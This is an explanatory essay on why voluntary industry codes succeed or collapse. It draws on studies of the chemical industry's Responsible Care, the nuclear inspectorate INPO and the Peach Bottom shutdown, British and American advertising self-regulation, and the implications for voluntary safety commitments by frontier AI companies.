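# Why voluntary industry codes in technology succeed or collapse

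## What a voluntary code is and why companies keep or break one

A voluntary industry code is a written set of rules that companies agree to follow although no law requires them to sign. Such codes cover truthful advertising, safety at chemical plants, age ratings for video games, the tracking of people across websites, hate speech on social media and, more recently, the testing of the most capable AI models for severe risks. Some have lasted for decades, while others collapsed before they were finished or once they began to cost their signatories money.

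Most of the systematic research on voluntary codes concerns pollution, the field where such codes are most common. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of that research, dates the first environmental codes to Japan in the 1950s and their worldwide spread to the 1990s, after critics in the Reagan and Thatcher years had attacked conventional regulation as rigid and costly.

The law does not require companies to adopt a voluntary code, but their customers may. American carmakers require their main suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and a supplier that declines risks losing its contracts. Industry Canada's *Voluntary Codes* (1998), a government leaflet, warns companies that breaking a code may expose them to regulatory or civil liability, and that codes alone may not be enough where a breach would endanger health, safety or the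 environment.

### Who writes the rules

Codes come in five main forms. In practice the forms differ in who can change the rules and who can punish a breach.

The loosest kind of code is one company's own published policy. It counts as a code under the definition Industry Canada used in its research, which covers standardised written commitments by "one or more" organisations outside any legislative regime. AI developers' frontier safety policies are examples. Each sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. A company that writes its own policy can also change it without anyone else's agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the leading AI laboratories for defining the risks, choosing the evaluation criteria, reporting on themselves and revising their commitments unilaterally.

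A trade association code commits every member to the same rules. The association can make following it a condition of membership, as the American chemical industry's association does with Responsible Care, its environmental and safety programme. Potoski and Prakash expect outsiders to trust such a code more than a single company's promise, partly because a group's rules are harder to change.

Companies draft a negotiated standard with outsiders. The World Wildlife Fund and Unilever, one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish, founded the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries. Changing such a standard can take a large majority. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, requires approval from two-thirds of the members who took part in the drafting and three-quarters of all members who vote.

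Governments also broker pledges by inviting companies to sign and publicising the signing, but they gain no new power to enforce the promises. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote to companies to recruit them to 33/50, a programme for cutting toxic emissions. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023.

In co-regulation, industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority formally approves or enforces them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), which governs broadcasting and video platforms, describes co-regulation as, at minimum, a legal link between the industry's scheme and the national legislator, with room for the state to step in if the scheme misses its objectives. The codes of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, are another example. The think tank interface describes them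 as formally voluntary instruments inside a binding framework, which can give them legal consequences in practice. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) treats self-regulation, co-regulation and ordinary regulation as points on a continuum, and its examples include financial firms that must join an industry scheme to obtain a licence.

### Four things that success can mean

People who call a code a success may be using any of four measures, and a code can do well on one but fail on another.

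Adoption is the number of companies that sign a code or, better, their share of the industry. By 2010, ISO 14001 had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries. Adoption this wide is not by itself evidence that pollution fell.

Compliance is the extent to which signatories follow the code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on how fully they had carried out their pledges. The best scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, and a government survey the next year found that they were not fully complying with them.

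Effect on the harm is the difference between the pollution, deception or danger that exists with the code and the amount that would have existed without it. This is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the code. The companies that join may already have been clean, so a simple comparison of members with non-members can overstate the code's effect. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less and comply better with government rules; their later review describes the environmental improvement as modest. A company can also comply fully without reducing the harm if the code requires only procedures and reports.

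A code's total effect is the number of members multiplied by the average improvement per member, so a strict code whose 10 members each cut 30 tonnes of emissions achieves less than a mild one whose 200 members each cut 3 tonnes.

A voluntary code is durable if signatories still do what it asks years later, including when it costs them money. A good first year is weak evidence of durability, because companies can sign while the rules are still cheap to follow. A code can also end without having failed, if the government adopts its content. American toymakers wrote a safety standard in 1976, for example, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned it into a mandatory rule in 2012.

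### A reputation that everyone shares

Competitors have reason to want a common code when customers or legislators cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, because an accident at one company then damages the reputation of all of them. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), treat an industry's reputation as a commons, like a shared fishery, that every company depends on and any company can spoil. Share price data support this view. In one study the paper cites, a drug recall by a single manufacturer took 1% off the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals. When Ford or Chrysler announced a recall, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall did.

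Each company has an interest in how its rivals behave, and a code is one way to influence them. But a better reputation for the industry helps every company in it, including those that spent nothing. A company that stays out, or signs and does little, saves the cost and keeps most of the benefit. This is free riding, and if enough companies do it, the work doesn't get done. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the point to frontier AI developers. One careless developer could devastate the whole industry, yet each has a strong incentive to cut corners while its competitors bear most of the cost.

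Two further problems arise among the companies that do join. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox describe adverse selection, in which an association cannot keep bad performers out and they join to disguise their record. These companies have the most to gain from membership, which helps them argue after an accident that they followed accepted practice and were not negligent. Moral hazard starts after joining. If the association cannot observe what its members do and enforce the code, a company may adopt the code's outward form but skip the effort, since membership already protects it. King and Lenox add that a code can work as a "smoke screen" by making companies look alike, when outsiders could otherwise learn something from how differently each responded to public pressure.

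*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) sorts companies by whether they join a voluntary code and whether they do the work it calls for. Leaders do both, laggards join without doing the work, loners do the work without joining, and free riders do neither. Leaders and laggards therefore look the same on a membership list.

Competitors have limited means of punishing a company that breaks a code. Antitrust law forbids them to organise a boycott, and Lenox expects fines to raise antitrust concerns too. A company can also resign rather than accept a penalty. That leaves expulsion, but an expelled company loses only the benefits of membership, so the threat is weak when those benefits are small.

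Some scholars doubt that explicit penalties are necessary. As King and Lenox summarise the argument, poor performers are embarrassed when their peers see their results, common rules gradually change what managers regard as normal, and regular meetings spread good methods. Responsible Care later became the main test of whether this is enough. However, Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to keep commitments to regulate themselves, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement by deterrence. If that holds generally, informal pressure works best on companies that already have good compliance records.

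### Regulating oneself to forestall the law

Economists have a less flattering account of why codes exist. The best-known version is in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett. Citizens who want a law must spend time and money informing themselves, organising and lobbying. If an industry partly cleans up in advance, they have less to gain from a campaign, and once it is no longer worth the effort, the industry escapes the stricter law. On this view, voluntary effort should rise with the threat of regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for that threat and found that a greater threat led companies to release less toxic material. Under some conditions both the industry and the public benefit, because they avoid a political fight.

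How much effort a company puts into a voluntary code depends on how likely it is that a law will be passed otherwise. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* models a regulator bargaining with a single polluter under the threat of legislation. There is always an agreement that benefits both, but how much the polluter cleans up under it depends on the probability of legislation.

The case of American mobile phone companies is fairly typical. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", or unexpectedly large phone bills. The industry association revised its code in 2011 to provide free usage alerts, and the Commission put its rule on hold but reserved the right to act if companies did not comply.

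A code that helps companies avoid a law may not be one that reduces harm. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) reports research that asked people how far they supported stricter government rules once companies had regulated themselves, and then simulated the political outcome. Without self-regulation, the side favouring regulation prevailed in 68% of cases. This fell to 4% if many companies adopted demanding rules and to 16% if many adopted undemanding ones. Demanding rules made little difference without broad participation. Real legislatures also respond to scandals and elections, but an industry that cares only about avoiding a law has a clear incentive to adopt undemanding rules widely, and has to decide whether lowering the figure from 16% to 4% is worth the expense of demanding ones.

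Potoski and Prakash accept that pre-emption explains some codes, including several that impose no real obligations, but they object that it cannot explain why campaign groups, often hostile to business, have founded codes in forestry and fishing. They also point out that a code's origin does not determine its results, since a programme that began as a way to avoid regulation may become serious later.

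### Codes as clubs

Avoiding a law benefits every company in the industry, but Potoski and Prakash build their theory on a benefit that only members receive. They borrow from the economics of clubs, which studies goods that many people can use at once but that an owner can withhold from those who have not paid, such as a toll bridge. In a voluntary code, the equivalent is the brand, which only members may use, and one member's use does not diminish another's. Members' main obligation is to do what the code requires, and in return customers, investors or regulators give them business, capital or goodwill.

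Some of these benefits are concrete. The Environmental Protection Agency told companies in its 33/50 program that they would get no special treatment, but a study that Potoski and Prakash cite found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for nonparticipants.

A club needs standards, which set out what members must do, and enforcement rules, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords", to deter shirking. The swords are outside audits, disclosure of information, and sanctions. Strict standards make the brand worth more per member but drive companies away, and few people recognise a brand with few members. Lax standards attract more companies, but once every company belongs, the brand no longer distinguishes any of them. LEED, the certification scheme for green buildings, partly avoids this trade-off by offering four tiers, from Certified to Platinum.

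Reputations change slowly, so outsiders have reason to suspect that a club will earn a good name and then quietly relax its rules. Sponsors can reassure them by giving independent people a say over rule changes or by requiring a supermajority to approve them. Companies have the opposite fear, that the rules will tighten once leaving has become expensive.

The theory's weak point is that it relies on an audience to reward members. People who tell pollsters that they favour green products often do not buy them. Potoski and Prakash note that organic food has done better, partly because buyers believe it benefits their own health. Some audiences punish companies for staying out of a code but do not reward them for joining. That is enough to make companies join, but it gives them little reason to do more than sign.

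### The calculation a company faces

One inequality covers all these motives. A company complies when

c ≤ b + p·s + d·L

Here c is the company's cost of compliance, and b is its private benefit from complying, such as new customers or fewer inspections. The chance that someone detects a breach is p, and the resulting sanction is s. L is the company's loss from new regulation, and d is how much its own compliance reduces the chance of that regulation. Club theory is mostly about b, and the pre-emption argument is mostly about d·L.

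In a simple example, complying with the code costs each company 10, regulation would cost each company 200, and compliance brings no private benefit. If every company complies, the chance of a law falls by 50 percentage points, with each company contributing an equal share of that fall. Each company then pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 100, so they all gain. But a company deciding alone counts only its own share of the fall. Among 100 companies, that share is half a percentage point, which is worth 1 (0.5% of 200). Defecting therefore saves the company 10 and raises its expected loss from regulation by 1.

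| Situation | d·L | p·s | Total benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 companies, no sanction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Defect |
| 4 companies, no sanction | 25 | 0 | 25 | 10 | Comply |
| 100 companies, 20% chance of a sanction of 60 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 10 | Comply |
| 4 companies, but full compliance lowers the chance of a law by only 10 points | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Defect |
| 4 companies, but the cost has risen to 30 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 30 | Defect |

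Without a sanction, the break-even point is 10 companies. The fourth row shows that having few companies is not enough to sustain a code if nobody expects a law. The last row shows how a code can collapse over time. The same four companies that kept the code at a cost of 10 abandon it at 30, though the threat of a law and the text of the code have not changed.

Equal shares are the most artificial assumption here. If a government will hold back only when, say, 60 of the 100 companies comply, a company that believes it is the sixtieth expects its compliance to secure all 50 points, worth 100 to it, and so has a strong incentive to comply. Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2008), reach a similar result in a formal model of an industry facing an emissions tax. Despite free riding, a subgroup of companies has an incentive to take part, and the industry as a whole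 prefers the agreement to the tax. Companies also differ in size. One that would lose 2,000 from regulation gains 10 from its half-point share, so it breaks even in an industry of 100 without any sanction. This is one reason large, prominent companies often start codes.

The inequality leaves out managers who comply because they think doing so is right, and the numbers are invented. But it shows which quantities to look for in a real case.

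### Conditions to test

Official bodies have already drawn up lists of what makes codes work. The European Union's directive calls a "legislative backstop" an important success factor and asks for specific targets, independent monitoring and effective enforcement. The OECD names seventeen factors, among them a small number of market players, high participation, clear objectives and sanctions. Its list rests on 23 case studies, most without independent evaluation, and the OECD acknowledges that they leave out areas where self-regulation has not been effective. A list drawn from survivors cannot show that the failures lacked the same features. For that one needs both kinds of case, and seven conditions to compare them on:

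- A credible regulatory threat. Companies expect a law if the code fails, and expect their own compliance to make that law less likely.
- Few firms, so that each one's conduct visibly affects the outcome and none can hide in the crowd.
- Low cost or private gain. The code asks for little that hurts, or pays its members back in customers, lower risk or lighter inspection, and goes on doing so as the market changes.
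- Breaches that outsiders can see without relying on the company's own account.
- A sanction that someone will apply. An association with the power to expel members, and no history of using it, does not meet this condition.
- Precise terms. A promise to take "appropriate" steps is hard to break and therefore hard to enforce.
- A gatekeeper, meaning a business that others depend on and that can refuse to deal with those who break the code, as a broadcaster can refuse an advertisement.

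## Chemicals and nuclear power: two industry codes with measured results

The American chemical and nuclear power industries each wrote a code after an accident at one company damaged the reputation of all the others. Chemical makers acted after a gas release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and nuclear utilities acted after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The chemical code, Responsible Care, relied mainly on companies' self-reports for its first decade, and economists have measured its effect on pollution. The nuclear utilities founded an inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which works alongside a federal regulator. Most of the evidence on INPO comes from case histories, one of which is unusually well documented.

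### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

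Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution and the handling of products after sale. Together the codes prescribed more than 100 management practices but left each company to choose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

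Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the code at first had no deadline, and that only a consultant who compiled the totals knew how any one company was doing. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

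### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested the programme using data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants must report their toxic chemical releases. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

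Adding up pounds of chemicals would have been misleading, because the inventory includes both methanol and phosgene, a chemical weapon. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the amount whose accidental release triggers emergency reporting. A pound of arsenic, with a threshold of one pound, counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others in the same narrow sector and year:

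relative emissions = E − (α + β₁s + β₂s²)

Here E is the plant's weighted emissions, s is its number of employees, and the bracketed term is the expected emissions for a plant of that size. A positive standardised score means that a plant is dirtier than its peers. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size, and its improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next.

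Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, as adverse selection would predict, and they then improved more slowly. Membership was associated with a small but statistically significant reduction in yearly improvement of 0.045, on a scale where one standard deviation is about 0.40. King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects model, which removes any lasting difference between companies by comparing each one with itself over time. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence either way, because such a model can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it down.

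They also compared the years before and after the code began. Non-members' yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by about 2. They suggest the difference may be because the programme directed outside pressure at companies that had not joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raised two objections to this work. First, a simple comparison of members with non-members makes the code look better than it is if already clean companies join, and worse if companies that struggle to cut pollution join to learn from others. Second, King and Lenox had estimated plant size in some years from a production ratio that plants reported, and many plants seem to have misunderstood the question. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

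To deal with self-selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local political pressure over a plant in New Jersey may give Dow Chemical a reason to join Responsible Care. All Dow's plants then count as members, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme comes closer to isolating the effect of membership. Another instrument was membership of the trade association before the code existed, when companies joined for its lobbying and publicity. The approach would fail if Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant. Statistical tests found no sign of such a problem, but they cannot rule it out.

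An early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, found no reliable effect of membership. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on pollution per employee ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. By 2013 the two economists had enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The estimate changed too much between versions to be treated as precise, but neither version found the average reduction the code was meant to produce.

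Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention two possible reasons why joining an environmental programme could increase pollution, though they did not set out to explain the effect. Regulators may watch members less closely, or companies may treat membership as a substitute for cleaning up.

### What the industry's own figures show

Totals based on companies' own reports look much better. Over the ten years King and Lenox studied, the whole industry's reported emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. Members also seem to have done better than non-members on one simple measure. Between 1990 and 2000, their average toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members.

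An association could truthfully report both figures, but neither shows that the code worked. The first includes companies that never joined, and the second compares groups with very different starting points. Members' plants emitted about three times as much per employee as other plants, and King and Lenox found that dirtier companies tend to improve faster whether or not they are members. A few very large polluters can also dominate such an average. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for each plant's earlier pollution and for self-selection, the members' advantage disappeared.

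A more serious gap is that both studies measured emissions, not accidents like Bhopal. King and Lenox left accidents out because they are too rare to reveal much about any one company. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that plant managers may have put the process safety code first because of Bhopal. Responsible Care could therefore have made a disaster less likely without reducing routine pollution, and neither study would have detected the improvement. A falling injury or accident rate published by the industry would not settle the matter either, without a comparison with similar companies outside the programme.

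### Certification, and the customers who insisted on it

The association tightened its checks in stages. In 1994 it offered members an optional review by a team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked that a company had the required systems, such as a written plan for transport accidents, but did not assess whether the plan would work. The company then decided who could read the report. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through a review.

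The association also increased peer pressure on its members. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for full adoption and began giving the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board. According to Nash, some companies reportedly resigned rather than improve. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them.

Third-party certification became compulsory only in 2002, after the last year of data in either study, so the results apply to the older, unchecked programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe the effect of certification as a question for future research. The closest comparison is ISO 14001, which requires outside audits, and the evidence on it is mixed. Prakash and Potoski found lower pollution among its members, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec that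 points the other way.

Responsible Care had a clearer influence on the companies its members did business with. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized chemical companies in which some managers said the code had barely changed what they did, while others called it a "whole new way of thinking". But all 16 companies had started auditing the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a few had dropped distributors that fell short.

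The distributors, tired of undergoing a different audit for each supplier, strengthened their own code. Their association made outside verification compulsory and expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part. It expelled nine more for refusing later on-site audits. Unlike the manufacturers' association, it had a strong commercial reason to be strict, because manufacturers could take their business elsewhere. This is good evidence that a gatekeeper can produce compliance, but Nash has no data on whether the distributors' accidents or emissions fell as a result.

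### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the best-known account of INPO and regards it as a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities after Three Mile Island, when a serious accident at any plant could threaten all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, likewise writes in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the companies support INPO because they recognize that any one utility's actions affect the rest.

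INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people at work and compare what it sees with INPO's performance objectives. The team includes INPO's own staff and experienced employees of other utilities. It judges the plant against a standard of excellence, which is higher than compliance with the NRC's rules. At an exit meeting, the team presents its findings to the utility's senior executives. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating; in the 1980s, the lowest was 5. Plants with poor ratings receive extra visits. INPO does not publish its ratings or reports.

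Much of the pressure on a badly rated plant comes from other chief executives. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, chief executives and other senior managers make up INPO's board, and every member company takes part in its annual conference. An executive whose plant performs badly therefore has to face peers who would share the consequences of an accident there.

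Some of those consequences are financial. Many utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer they own. NEIL requires its members to join INPO, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that INPO's inspections now influence NEIL's premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act also makes every operator contribute to the costs of a major accident at any plant once private insurance runs out, as Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI.

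The NRC can also revoke a plant's licence or order the plant to shut down. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows how INPO dealt with a member that would not improve. The main evidence is a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. Austin, a senior company executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC, and it is now in the commission's public files (Austin 1988).

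INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and sent a second letter after managers reacted defensively at the exit meeting. Another visit and a private meeting followed in April 1986. That October the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the rating by one grade.

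On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down its two reactors. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, explains that the commission had received information that month about operators sleeping on duty or leaving the control room area unattended. The information came from General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to raise standards on each shift. They went to the NRC after Philadelphia Electric failed to act on their complaints. In the company's own interviews, at least one person described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber band fights.

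INPO became much tougher after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but the changes were unlikely to last. In September INPO put the plant back in the lowest category. When the chief operating officer resisted letting INPO read the interviews, Pate insisted and got access. In its January 1988 letter, INPO blamed senior management and argued that operators had become scapegoats while nobody at head office appeared to have answered for the failure. It also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

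The plant stayed shut for more than two years. One reactor returned to service in May 1989 and the other in December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history.

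INPO's record here is mixed. It identified the decline early, was blunt about it in private and eventually went over the managers' heads to the board. But the shutdown came 27 months after its first warning, and the reactors kept running in the meantime. Insurance does not seem to have helped much. In November 1984, Philadelphia Electric had authorised INPO to send its evaluation reports to the insurer NEIL, but Pate's detailed chronology records no action by NEIL.

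The regulator was also slow. In June 1986 an NRC assessment described sloppy work and "a sense of complacency", and in November the commission's chairman met the chief executive privately. The NRC, which had the power to close the plant, finally stopped the reactors after receiving evidence from whistleblowers. King and Lenox write that INPO has twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, INPO did not ask to share the letter until nine months after that plant's shutdown order.

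### Comparing the two codes

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 130 to 160 in King and Lenox's data | Fewer, all of them running nuclear plants |
| Shared costs of an accident | Mainly reputation | Reputation, mutual insurance and payments required by law |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with optional reviews from 1994 | Regular visits by INPO staff and people from other utilities |
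| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association says it never used | Poor ratings, pressure from other executives, higher premiums |
| Legal backstop | Environmental law, but no agency that checked the code | A regulator that can shut the plant |
| Evidence | Emissions data for members and non-members | Case histories, with no comparison group |

King and Lenox drew on Rees to make a similar comparison, and added that regulation limited economic competition among nuclear utilities. That probably made it easier to share safety lessons, since a utility that helped another was not helping a rival win its customers. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. INPO's inspectors were well informed about Peach Bottom, but they worked for an organisation that the utilities had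 created.

INPO keeps its ratings secret, so people living near Peach Bottom could not learn from INPO in January 1986 that the plant had received the lowest grade, or use that fact to press for changes. Confidentiality may encourage staff to speak more openly to inspectors and operators to accept harsher criticism. Philadelphia Electric's managers were defensive anyway, and for a time they withheld the interviews from the inspectors too. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether plants improve after a bad rating, or whether ratings predict accidents. The chemical studies were possible only because the law requires plants to disclose their releases.

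It is hard to isolate the effect of the code in either industry. Chemical companies chose whether to join, and even a good instrumental variable corrects for that self-selection only if its assumptions hold. Nuclear power has no non-members to compare with members, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that a programme's effect is hard to identify when nearly every company in an industry adopts it at the same time. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO, the regulator or both could have made the industry safer. Comparing the two industries doesn't solve this, because they differ in almost every row of the table. The contrast fits the view that inspection and a legal backstop matter, but it cannot show how much each contributes.

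This uncertainty matters for AI because nuclear power has become a popular model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes work on domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic that proven frameworks can carry over. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI, and address recommendations to both regulators and industry consortia. But by their own account, they studied two industries in which consortia were key to improving safety. Adding Responsible Care to the comparison would give a less encouraging picture of what an industry body achieves by default.

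The nuclear arrangement is changing. At a conference session in March 2026, transcribed in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), officials discussed streamlining federal oversight because the industry had performed well for so long. INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, said INPO now monitors plants continuously instead of assessing them every couple of years, and shares far more information with the NRC than it did 13 years earlier. Better information could make up for some of the lost federal inspections. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports the argument that a constant threat of stricter regulation is crucial to keeping the system working, and lighter oversight might weaken that threat.

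## Advertising: codes on truthful claims and codes on tracking

Advertising allows a closer comparison than chemicals and nuclear power do, because the same industry has codes on what advertisements may claim and codes on how advertisers track people across websites. In the United States, a single organisation has enforced codes of both kinds. The codes on claims have run for more than 50 years. The first American code on tracking lost almost all its members within a few years, and independent researchers found large gaps in compliance after the industry revived it.

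### The British Advertising Standards Authority

The British advertising industry set up two bodies in the early 1960s. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the rules, which require advertisements to be legal, decent, honest and truthful. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides whether an advertisement breaks them.

Advertisers fund the system through a levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space, or £1 on a £1,000 poster campaign. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, media agencies add the levy to their invoices automatically and separate boards collect it, so the ASA never learns who has paid. Payment is voluntary and the rulings apply to everyone, so companies could free ride, but the levy still supplied £11.1 million of the ASA's £12.6 million income in 2025, according to its *2025 Financial Report* (2026). The automatic charge probably helps, because a company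 has to make an effort to avoid paying. It works less well online, where about 75% of British advertising money is now spent, because many advertisers there buy space directly from platforms instead of through agencies. Google, Meta and TikTok make their own contributions, and the ASA's funding board wants the big platforms to collect the levy from their direct customers too.

Most complaints come from the public. In 2025 the ASA resolved 40,119 complaints about 25,397 cases. The ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* shows how few led to a full investigation:

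| Outcome in 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| No investigation | 22,220 |
| Informal investigation | 2,794, of which 2,728 led to action |
| Formal investigation | 383, of which the ASA upheld 279 at least in part |

Complaints led to action in about 3,000 cases, but ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* counts 22,383 advertisements that companies amended or removed because of the two bodies' work. Most of those changes probably began with the ASA's own monitoring, which used AI to scan nearly 60 million online advertisements that year.

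ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* states that they successfully enforced 97% of formal investigations from January to June, up from 92% a year earlier. This figure covers only advertisements that the ASA had already investigated. Its surveys of whole categories better indicate how advertisers behave when nobody has complained. Of nearly 6,000 online alcohol advertisements that the ASA collected in early 2025, 96% appeared to follow the rules. Social media influencers, who must label paid posts as advertising, did much worse. Only 57% of the influencer advertisements that the ASA checked complied, up from 35% in 2021, and 34% carried no label at all. Influencers are numerous and often inexperienced, which may explain part of the gap. Unlabelled advertisements are also hard to complain about, because viewers may not know that anyone paid for them.

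### What happens when a British advertiser refuses

The ASA cannot fine anyone. When an advertiser ignores it, CAP's compliance team usually allows five working days to fix a clear breach, or 24 hours if the ASA has already investigated. After that, CAP's procedures allow the team to ask whoever carries the advertisement to remove it. Media owners' terms of business generally refer to the code. Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo have also volunteered to act quickly when CAP notifies them of a clear breach. These companies are the gatekeepers of the British system because advertisers need them to reach their audience.

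The ASA also names persistent offenders on its website and sends media owners warnings called Ad Alerts, which appear in the ASA's *Codes and rulings*. If none of this works, it can refer a misleading advertiser to Trading Standards, the local authorities' consumer protection service, which decides for itself whether to investigate, according to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*. The law firm RPC's *ASA refers Viagogo to Trading Standards for misleading advertising* noted that the possible penalties for the ticket resale site included fines and up to two years in prison. The ASA's *Compliance update* calls this legal backstop vital but seldom needed.

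On television and radio, by contrast, the ASA regulates advertising day to day under a contract from Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator. The ASA's *About regulation* describes this arrangement as co-regulation. Ofcom licenses the broadcasters, so they have a strong reason to drop an advertisement that the ASA has ruled against.

### The American system: competitors as complainants

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, resembles a private court for businesses. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026), NAD closed 143 cases in 2025. Competitors brought 106, NAD opened 34 from its own monitoring, public interest groups brought three and consumers brought none.

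NAD asks the advertiser for evidence and then recommends that it keep, change or drop the claim. The losing party can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board (NARB). Participation is voluntary, but a company that refuses to take part or to follow the recommendation faces a press release and a referral to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal law against deceptive advertising. In 2025 NAD made 12 referrals to government, about one for every 12 cases it closed. Four of them followed a compliance review, in which NAD checks whether an advertiser did what it had promised.

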